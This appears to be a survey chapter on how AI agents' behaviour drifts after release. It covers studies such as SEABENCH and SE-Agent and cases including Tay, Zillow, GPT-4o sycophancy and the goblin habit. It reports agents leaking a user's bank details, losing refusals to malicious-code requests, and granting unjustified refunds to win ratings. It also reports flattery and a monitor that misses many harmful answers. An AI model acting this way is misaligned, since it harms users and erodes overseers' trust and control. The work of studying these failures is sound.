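*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful rule that later did harm. The agent, running on the model Grok 4.3, was a personal assistant to a fictional woman called Alice Chen. After each early task, it received feedback on how fully it had done the job and could then edit its own instructions. It wrote a permanent rule to always include the member's full ID number, group number, and employer and provider names in benefits and insurance paperwork. That makes sense on a claim form, because an insurer may reject a form with a number missing.

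In a later task, Alice asked the agent for a casual message telling her friend Bob that household paperwork might make her late for dinner. The message included her insurance numbers, her bank account number, her balance and several recent payments. A second agent, which could not edit its files, handled the same request safely.

The rule was only one of the causes. Alice's request asked the agent to give Bob the ID numbers and banking details, and the rule did not mention bank accounts. The earlier feedback seems to have made the agent more willing to go along with a bad request, which is a weaker effect than making it leak the details unprompted.

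### A coding agent that refused less

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger change in SE-Agent, a coding agent they ran on a model with 480 billion parameters. The agent went through three rounds of learning on 50 real software problems, saving summaries of what had worked as strategies. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers also gave it 160 requests for malicious programs, first without the saved strategies and then with them.

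The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests without the strategies and 87 with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests that produced the malicious program, rose from 0.6% (one request) to 20.6% (33 requests). In the other 40 cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded.

Shao and colleagues describe the fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% as 45%. This is a drop of 45 percentage points, and also about 45% of the original rate, but only because that rate was close to 100%. The two measures differ widely for another agent in the same study, whose refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, a drop of 31 percentage points, or 85% of the original rate.

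The two tests differed in the agent's instructions as well as its memory. In the first, the agent was told only that it was a helpful coding assistant. In the second, it was also encouraged to use its past successes to complete the current task. That encouragement may explain some of the fall in refusals, whatever the memories contained. Repeating the second test with irrelevant memories would separate the two effects.

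Results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, suggest that details of the set-up matter. Shao and colleagues gave it the same 160 requests in two set-ups, and its refusal rate differed by ten percentage points before it had learned anything.

| Agent and what it changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
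| Qwen2.5-72B, memory | 46.3% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow rewrote the agent's steps over 20 rounds to raise its score on short programming exercises. The best workflow generated three answers and chose one, favouring more detailed answers. For a malicious request, the most detailed answer was sometimes the most harmful.

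Simple reminders helped somewhat. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. Refusals rose to 66.9%, attack success fell to 13.1%, and the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. A safety reminder in the workflow's choosing step helped less, lowering attack success from 83.1% to 77.5%.

### One well-rated refund

An agent can also learn from its memories to pursue good ratings in ways that harm the user or the company. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of how earlier actions had turned out. In one customer service case, refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explaining the company's policy only 2% of the time. A customer then asked what the exchange policy was, and the agent refunded their latest order. In one run of all 40 cases,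 Gemini 2.5 Pro acted inappropriately in 39 and GPT-5 in 14. None of the seven models did so without the memories.

In these cases, the researchers wrote the lopsided record that the models responded to. In a further experiment, a customer service agent built up its own record over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

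Changes in weights were more gradual. The study also examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the model's safety declined little by little, although the researchers found nothing harmful in the problems or solutions. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

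### Comparing each agent with a fixed copy

SEABENCH tests whether an agent's own updates cause its later failures. Das and colleagues built 48 sequences of tasks around the emails, calendar, finances and other records of a user named Alice. In each sequence, the agent does five tasks it can learn from, then takes five safety tests with learning switched off. It may change only one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory or its skills. A copy that doesn't learn takes the same tests for comparison.

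Across three models, the agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed copies. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of the 720 tests, while the fixed copies never did.

The fixed copy had zero failures largely because of how the researchers chose the tests. They began with tests that the fixed copy passed safely, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the agent that had learned would fail. The 316 failures therefore show that such cases exist and what they look like, but not how common they are.

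The results for all the versions they tried, including those they discarded, are more informative. In 3,435 attempts each, the agents that had learned failed 1,105 times (32%) and the fixed copies 833 times (24%). In 514 cases only the agent that had learned failed, and in 242 only the fixed copy did. Learning therefore made failures about a third more common. Even this comparison probably overstates the difference in ordinary use, because the versions came from a search for tests that the agents that had learned would fail.

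Agents that could edit their skills failed the most tests, 134 of 240, compared with 93 for agents that could edit their standing instructions and 89 for those that could edit their memory. One agent saved a tool that hid private details only on request instead of by default. Such a mistake can recur every time the agent runs the tool, even if nothing in its reasoning looks wrong.

This also limits the remedy that Das and colleagues tested, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and stops answers that look unsafe. In a trial on one of the models, it caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful answers that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to skills.

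### Habits learned from easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied whether training before release protects an agent from what it learns afterwards. They trained two further versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to write and run code when solving mathematics problems. One learned by DPO and the other by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The agents then worked on up to five easy problems before a hard one.

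A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points. An agent lost 0.7 points for running code and 0.2 for reasoning without it, so if it could solve the problem either way, its net score was 0.5 with code and 1.0 without. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points, so running code gave a higher average score there if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

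| Model | Used code on hard problems, at first | After five easy problems | Correct on hard problems, at first | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Trained with DPO | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 33% | 25% |

The training made both versions use code more at first, but five easy problems removed most or all of that increase. The drop is much too large to be due to chance. Han and colleagues conclude that the trained versions ended up less accurate than the original, but that ranking is uncertain because, with only 157 hard problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

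The agents were instructed to maximise reward and to draw a lesson from their past results. An agent that stops paying for code after five easy problems is following those instructions and generalising badly from a few examples. Han and colleagues describe this as a loss of alignment, but the agent's goal need not have changed.

A second experiment tested whether behaviour spreads between agents. Eight copies of a model each chose whether to put money into a shared pool. If enough of them contributed, everyone's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, the contributors lost 20%. The researchers called contributing "collusion" and trained versions of the model to avoid it using DPO and GRPO, which reduced contributions at first. When four contributors were enough, the original model contributed 76.8% of the time, the DPO version 57.1% and the GRPO version 35.7%.

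The agents then saw what the others had chosen and what everyone had earned. In one game with the GRPO version, five of the eight contributed in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight contributors, early attempts usually failed and the agents stopped contributing. So copies can lead each other by example to abandon a trained preference, at least in a game where the new behaviour pays. But the agents' instructions described an investment and asked them to end with as much money as possible, so the result is weak evidence about the spread of harmful aims.

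The effects of training lasted better in a third experiment, in which eight agents bargained over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some were assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Over six rounds, the original model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their assigned roles, while the version trained with DPO rarely did.

### Lost skills and changed goals

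An agent may do worse on a task because it has lost the ability or because it is now pursuing a different goal. These problems need different remedies, since practice can restore a lost ability but may only make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines the abilities of agents that keep learning. In one experiment, an agent serving airline, shop and telecoms customers began with a workflow that suited simple requests, then revised it to handle complex ones. The agent tended to add another check each time a complex request failed. The workflow eventually became so restrictive that it rejected valid but unexpected actions and abandoned requests it could have completed.

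In another experiment, an agent kept a limited number of mathematical skills and deleted those it used least. After it moved from geometry to number theory, new skills replaced the geometry ones. Someone who returned to geometry a month later would find the agent worse at it, although its aims had not changed.

Yu and colleagues explain such losses with a short calculation. Let $g$ be the direction in which a new task pushes the agent's state, $\eta$ the size of the step, and $H$ a matrix describing how sharply errors on old tasks rise as the state moves away from its best point for them. For a small step, errors on the old tasks rise by about

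$$\frac{\eta^2}{2} \, g^\top H g$$

If the new task changes only things that the old tasks do not depend on, this is zero and the agent forgets nothing. The formula fits weights better than text files, because changes to a text file are never infinitely small. But an agent that edits text files can also forget an older task if it rewrites a rule that the task needed.

The remedy penalises changes to the parts that earlier tasks relied on. For skills, this meant merging similar entries before deleting any. After its revisions, the customer service agent running on GPT-5.1 completed 52.8% of simple requests with the remedy and 41.8% without it. The remedy also improved its results on complex requests. For memory, the average loss on old tasks shrank from 2.3% to 0.7%. In geometry, the remedy added less than half a point. Most of these comparisons are between the final results of two methods,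 so the 11-point gap on simple requests measures the benefit of the remedy, not how much the agent had forgotten since the start.

SE-Agent does not seem to have stopped refusing requests because it lost skill, since its coding improved over the same period. The reminder that memories were only for reference restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals. One sentence cannot teach a model to recognise malware, so the agent must still have been able to recognise it in at least those 20 requests. It is harder to say whether the agent's goals had changed, because it may simply have treated the requests as more software problems to solve.

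### How long earlier experience delays a reversal

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a learner that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. They call it socialization when such a learner picks up the right balance from the behaviour people reward. They ask how long the effect lasts if the learner later enters an environment that rewards only completed tasks.

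Suppose students sometimes ask the study assistant to write their graded coursework. In its first $n_H$ encounters with such a request, people reward it for refusing. The company then retrains it in a setting that rewards only finished work. After $n$ encounters there, the assistant writes the coursework with probability

$$f_n = \frac{\alpha + n}{\alpha + \beta + n_H + n}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the assistant's initial expectations. If both are 1, the assistant starts out equally likely to write the coursework or refuse, and each encounter then adds one to the count for one of those two options.

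With $n_H = 100$, the assistant enters the new setting with a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. The probability takes another 100 encounters to reach a half, so in this model reversing a disposition takes as much experience as forming it did.

The first violation comes much sooner. After 12 encounters, the assistant is more likely than not to have written at least one piece of coursework, although its chance of doing so in any one encounter is only about 11%. More early experience gives limited protection against this. Raising $n_H$ from 10 to 1,000 delays the reversal from 10 encounters to 1,000, but it delays the typical first violation only from 4 encounters to 37. The first violation comes even earlier when many copies work at once. If 100 copies each face the request once, with $n_H = 100$, the chance that at least one of them writes the coursework is 63%.

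The long delay before a reversal depends on the learner giving every past encounter equal weight. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that moves its probability a tenth of the way towards whatever was rewarded last. This learner reverses within seven encounters, however long its earlier experience.

One experiment tested the idea in very small neural networks that received two numbers describing each situation. The networks first met each situation about 139 times in an environment that rewarded following the rule in some situations. A network that kept rehearsing its whole history broke the rule in those situations 12% of the time after 21 task-only encounters with each, close to the formula's prediction of 14%. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such encounters. Rehearsing old safety examples had a similar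 benefit in the language models of Minder and colleagues.

Agents with written memories may follow neither rule. In the customer service simulation, one well-rated refund changed the agent's behaviour despite how it had acted in the first 50 rounds. A language model interprets its memories instead of counting them, so one example that seems to explain what earns a high rating may outweigh dozens of others.

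### Three routes to changed goals

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which an agent's goals could change after release.

The developer may lose control over how the agent generalises. Before release, the developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work its users give it, which nobody has selected with its character in mind. Similarly, a person whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time. In one 2026 experiment, an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that AI had written it, a task that rewards mild deception.

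Reflection can also change how an agent behaves. An agent told to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't fully be both, and may rank one above the other. It might also come to see several of its values as examples of a single broader one, as some people do when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. An agent with a lasting memory can save its conclusion and act on it in later tasks. The results could be good or bad, and would be hard to predict from the original training.

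Goals may also spread between copies of an agent that share memories or weight updates. Selection could favour copies that care about influencing the future, because they have a reason to write notes that pass on their values and other copies don't. Some chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere.

| Route | Evidence so far | What researchers have yet to test |
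|---|---|---|
| Lost control over generalisation | Shao and colleagues and Das and colleagues found unsafe behaviour after ordinary tasks | Whether goals changed, as well as habits, and what happens over months |
| Reflection on goals | None from these experiments, whose agents reflected on feedback about tasks | Whether agents revise their own values, and whether the revisions last |
| Spread between copies | Han and colleagues found that agents copied a profitable choice from one another | Whether values spread through a shared memory |

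Opinions differ most about reflection. In a small survey of AI safety researchers, eight of nine expected language-model agents that learn after release to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to make the first such agents that can do most human jobs drift significantly from their goals. One respondent thought reflection was most likely in an agent that has conflicting tendencies or faces an unfamiliar situation, and less likely in one that already has a single goal. Another route is spread between copies, which one respondent considered already relevant to today's agents, while another saw little difference between it and the other routes. The survey shows that researchers disagree, but it has too few answers to give much evidence about who is right.

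### What short sequences leave out

The agents in these experiments had far less experience than they would get in ordinary use. SEABENCH agents learn from five tasks, SE-Agent learned from 50 problems, and the customer service simulation lasted 100 rounds, while someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day gives it about 600 a month. The researchers also chose much of that experience to expose a particular weakness, whereas most tasks in ordinary use would be unrelated to any rule the agent might overextend.

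In ordinary use, people also correct an agent's mistakes. If Bob received Alice's bank details, he would probably tell her, and she could delete the rule that afternoon. A company would notice if its service agent refunded everyone who asked about exchanges. The experiments contain few such corrections, so they may make lasting harm look more likely than it is. Some failures would go unnoticed for longer, though. Alice might never learn that her assistant had reported a guess to a colleague as a confirmed fact.

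Other omissions could make the experiments too reassuring. A SEABENCH agent can change only one part of itself, whereas a working agent might save a careless note, build a skill on it and then delete the note. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators could probably construct a memory as large as a real one but would struggle to reproduce the chain of events that led to each entry. The effect of one memory may depend on another saved months earlier.

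Most of these agents also stored what they learned as text. Agents that change their weights are harder to correct, and the evidence on them here comes from training runs on narrow tasks such as coding and medical questions.

The experiments so far are better evidence of how an agent can go wrong than of how often it will. The 8-point gap between learning and fixed agents in SEABENCH is the closest to a measured rate, but it comes from a search for failures rather than from ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers could copy the files of working agents each month, with their users' consent, and give the same tests to each copy and to an agent with empty files. They would need to continue for some time, because the customer service agent looked stable for its first 50 rounds.

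## What happened to systems in public use

Products in public use get what the agents in those experiments lacked: months or years of ordinary tasks, and users who complain, correct mistakes and sometimes exploit them. But nobody holds the conditions fixed, so it is often hard to tell why a product's behaviour changed. People tend to call any such change "drift", although it can have three different causes:

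- The system learned from use, so its own state changed without anyone editing it.
- The developer changed the system, for example by releasing a new version or altering a reward.
- The world changed around a system that stayed the same.

The remedy depends on the cause. An operator can reset a system that has learned something harmful or withdraw a bad update, but neither step helps if house prices have started to move in a new way. One cause can also lead to another, for example when a company reacts to a changing market by overriding its own model.

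### Tay and the users of Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a good-natured young American woman, and what people wrote to it influenced its replies. The most important early decision was to let anyone on a large public network influence it in this way. In less than 24 hours, according to Motherboard, Tay was posting racist messages, denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. The posts were public, so people noticed at once. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

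A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's ability to comment. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and went on to produce offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, because a program that never changes can still repeat a user's slur a minute after release. The original posts suggest either that Tay had changed or that users had drawn out something present from the start. The speed of the change in Tay's posts is strong evidence that users caused it, but how much Tay had learned is much less clear.

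Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. Santa Clara University cites a New York Times report that millions of young people there exchanged messages with it every day, often after a break-up or the loss of a job. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the apology, said that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did. XiaoIce had by then been in use for about two years, which makes it the nearest thing to a stable counterpart to Tay. The comparison is loose, because the two chatbots also differed in language and platform, and the favourable account of XiaoIce comes partly from its maker. But it helps to explain why Microsoft missed the danger, since the company's best evidence about how people would treat Tay came from users who had not attacked XiaoIce.

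### Zillow's home-buying model

The American property website Zillow began buying homes in April 2018. Its business Zillow Offers used an algorithm to help set a cash offer, then renovated each house and resold it. This early decision meant that the company had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. On a call with investors, Zillow Group (2021) explained that it had tested its forecasting on historical data and had aimed to stay within 200 basis points (2 percentage points) of breaking even. On a $400,000 house, that target allowed a profit or loss of $8,000.

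The pandemic briefly froze the housing market, and then prices rose faster than ever before. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made a profit of 5.76% per house, or about $23,000 on a $400,000 house. For the fourth quarter, it expected a loss of 5% to 7%, or $20,000 to $28,000. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the forecasts had missed in both directions by much more than the company had thought possible.

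Outsiders could see some of the trouble in Zillow's own listings. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Bank of America examined more than 300 of the company's houses and concluded that overpaying had left it exposed to even a mild cooling of the market. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close the business, write down the value of its houses by about $304 million and cut a quarter of its staff (Zillow Group, 2021). Barton told investors that the company could have adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more shocks.

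Zillow's shareholders offer a different explanation in their lawsuit. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, they allege that the algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its purchase targets. A court summarised the rest of the complaint in an order that Zillow Group (2026) reproduced in its appeal to the US Supreme Court. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, managers allegedly added up to 7% to the algorithm's offers, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut the rates it paid renovators, and many then turned down its work, which left it with houses it could not sell.

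No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Zillow denied fraud, and Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, reports that the company settled without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval. However, Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the managers' additions until later in November 2021, so their existence does not seem to be in dispute. An addition of seven per cent on a $400,000 house is $28,000, the top of the range of expected losses on such a house, so either a bad forecast or the managers' additions could explain most of the loss.

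Zillow's gain in the second quarter fits a model that lagged behind a rising market, so there is good evidence that the market changed and the forecasts failed. There is much weaker evidence on how much of the later losses came from the model and how much from the people who overrode it. If the shareholders are right, the company changed because the market did. The original business plan would have added to the pressure, because Zillow expected steady profits only once it was buying homes on a large scale.

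Historical tests may also have missed the effect of sellers choosing which offers to accept. A seller can refuse an offer that is too low and take one that is too high. Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. If the accepted offers tended to be the generous ones, the company would have overpaid on average even if its forecasts were right on average.

A related algorithm, the Zestimate, continued to supply price estimates on Zillow's website after the home-buying business closed, according to *Price Prediction Turns Perilous*. This does not show that the estimates remained accurate. An estimate that is $25,000 too high costs Zillow very little when it only appears on the website, but the same error in a purchase could wipe out the profit on a house. The company's decision about how to use a forecast therefore strongly affected how much market change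 the system could survive.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, explained that the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, 2018). The old ranking already counted reactions, comments and shares. Mosseri wrote that the new one would also predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and move those posts up. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2021), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being.

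Facebook turned this aim into a score for "meaningful social interactions". *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict* explains that likes added to the score, but shares, comments and other reactions added more. At the end of January, the company pointed out that people were spending less time on the site after changes to the feed, as Huddleston (2018) reported in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*. Publishers had not had time to adjust to the new ranking in those few weeks, when the company appeared to be putting its users' welfare first.

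By the autumn, publishers had adjusted. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to warn that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes his example, a BuzzFeed post about things that white people say. It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding readers.

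To see how this could happen, take invented weights of one point for a like and five for a share or comment, whether the comment is angry or friendly. BuzzFeed's post would then get 145,000 points from its shares and comments, and an article about animals that people only liked would need 145,000 likes to match it.

Facebook's researchers found, in internal memos, that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it earned comments and reactions. They also concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts amplified angry voices, since misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. The memos became public in September 2021, when Hagey and Horwitz reported on them in the Wall Street Journal. Zuckerberg had resisted some of the proposed fixes, according to the University of Notre Dame's summary of *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform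 a Healthier Place*.

Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018, and the effects grew because publishers learned what the score rewarded and adapted their posts to it. The system then ranked those new posts, creating a feedback loop that can occur even if the scoring rule never changes.

There is a fairly strong case that Facebook's 2018 ranking change altered publishers' behaviour. A publisher and Facebook's own researchers gave similar accounts despite their different interests, and the incentive is easy to understand. The case is weaker for the wider claim that the ranking made users angrier. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports the company's reply that partisan divisions are older than the change. That is a fair objection to blaming the ranking for political hostility in general, but it does not explain why publishers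 said they had changed their posts.

### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In spring 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal when it trained an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

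OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's usual checks had not caught the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the test and trial results over their impressions. The user trial was particularly unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattering answers that earned good ratings would look like an improvement both in training and in the trial.

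The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good individually but that together they had tipped the balance towards sycophancy. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the new signals have a combined weight of $w$, the total scores are

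$$\text{honest} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds a third. If two new signals each have a weight of 0.2, either one passes a test by itself, but their combined weight of 0.4 makes the model prefer flattery.

The update almost certainly caused the behaviour, because it appeared with the update and ended when OpenAI restored the old version. The role of the thumbs ratings is less certain. OpenAI said they probably amplified the behaviour, but its account gives no results for versions with one change removed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's initial explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

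OpenAI had changed the model, but the way people used it had also changed. OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year before. Flattery that does little harm in an answer about a poem could do serious harm to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and deciding that problems with a model's personality or honesty could block its release.

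### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less harmful habit in more detail. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". To train it, OpenAI rewarded answers in that style, but unintentionally also rewarded metaphors about goblins and gremlins. These metaphors spread with the playful style, much as floppy ears spread among foxes bred for tameness.

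After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses since the release, and "gremlin" 52% more common, but neither increase seemed alarming. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

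Researchers then compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words. The model received this reward only when it was instructed to be nerdy, but during training its mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction.

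Mentions of goblins probably spread partly because OpenAI reused its models' answers. Some rewarded answers contained goblins, the model produced more of them, and OpenAI then used some of its output as examples for fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the case as one in which training one tendency unintentionally changed another. OpenAI's training caused the change, since the model did not learn from its users after release, but the loop between old answers and new training data resembles learning from use.

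The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins outlasted the Nerdy personality that had produced it. OpenAI withdrew that personality in March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of them, as well as of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to prevent such mentions.

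This is the best-supported causal account among these cases, because the researchers examined the reward itself and followed the habit through training. They did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward, so they cannot say how many goblins would have appeared anyway. The account also does not show that more serious tendencies spread as easily. An occasional goblin attracts few complaints, so this habit may have lasted longer than one that people found harmful.

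### A model that worked for longer than its tests

Behaviour sometimes looks new only because nobody has tested for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone on a task for very long periods. In limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI attributes these actions largely to the model's persistence. Earlier models tended to stop at an obstacle, while this one often kept trying. It was also worse at retaining its instructions late in a long session.

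OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps could be unacceptable even when each one looked fine. Staff then reran a few of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

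These failures can be explained without any of the three causes of drift. The model may have had the same tendencies from its first day, and the longer tasks gave it more opportunities to act on them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few incidents and from comparison with earlier models that also differed in other ways. Because of the early decision to build a persistent model, shorter tests did not predict its behaviour well. OpenAI found this out before the public had access because it began with a small group of its own staff.

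### Why incident records give a partial picture

Six cases cannot show how often early decisions go wrong, partly because people report failures much more than successes. If 50 of 1,000 systems fail, and journalists write about half of the failures but only 1% of the successes, 25 of their roughly 35 stories will be about failures, even though 95% of the systems work. Similarly, OpenAI's account of sycophancy mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but examines only the one that went wrong.

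Companies also choose most of what outsiders learn. OpenAI decided to publish its investigations and could leave things out. But journalists made Facebook's memos public, and the details about Zillow's managers and contractors came from shareholders seeking damages. Even an independent collection may rely on a company's account. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, includes Microsoft's apology among its reports on Tay.

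The companies' explanations suit their interests to some extent. Microsoft blamed hostile users, Zillow blamed an unpredictable market and Facebook blamed old political divisions. Each explanation is at least partly plausible, but each also draws attention away from a decision the company made. OpenAI did blame its own training, in cases where it could also describe a fix.

The hardest problem is that nobody saw how the same system would have behaved after a different early decision, though in some of these cases the company could have found out, at least roughly.

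| System | The comparison that is missing | How practical it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | The same chatbot with users who did not attack it | Easy, with a few thousand invited users |
| Zillow Offers | The same model in the same months, without managers' additions | Possible in a few cities |
| Facebook's ranking | The same publishers under the old ranking | Very difficult, because publishers respond to the whole feed |
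| GPT-4o | The same update without the thumbs ratings | Possible, at the cost of another training run |
| Goblins | The same model without the Nerdy reward | Possible, at the cost of another training run |
| Long-running model | An equally capable model that gives up sooner | Difficult, because persistence is part of its ability |

Facebook could have kept a small group of users on the old ranking to see how ranking the same posts differently affected people. This would not have shown what publishers would have written under the old ranking. If 1% of users had kept the old feed, BuzzFeed would still have written for the other 99%, and both groups would have received its angrier posts. Testing the new ranking on only 1% of users would also have missed its effect on publishers, who would have had no reason to change their posts. A trial across a whole country would have captured more of that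 effect, since many publishers write mainly for readers at home.

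## Predicting large-scale behaviour from small tests

A small test can mislead a company in two ways. A small model may behave differently from a larger one trained by the same method. And a model may answer thousands of test questions safely but fail once millions of people use it, even if the model never changes. The company with the study assistant would face both problems if it tried its ideas on a small model and then tested the finished product in three schools before selling it to three thousand.

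### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text. For each token in a sample, developers take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers fit it to small models and use it to estimate the loss of a larger one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens, it is

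$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. $E$ and the other constants all come from the fit. If $a$ is 0.3, increasing the number of parameters tenfold halves the second term. A term that adds 0.4 to the loss at one size therefore adds 0.2 at ten times that size and 0.1 at a hundred times.

The formula works for surprisingly small models if developers tune them well. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. No law was visible when they tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but with 256 combinations the law was accurate. Forecasts for much larger models were less reliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs gave similar predictions near the data but very different values of $E$,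 which makes up most of the loss at large sizes.

### Why behaviour can jump when loss does not

A particular behaviour can change abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with the same independent chance of being right, and counts as correct only if all ten are right.

| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
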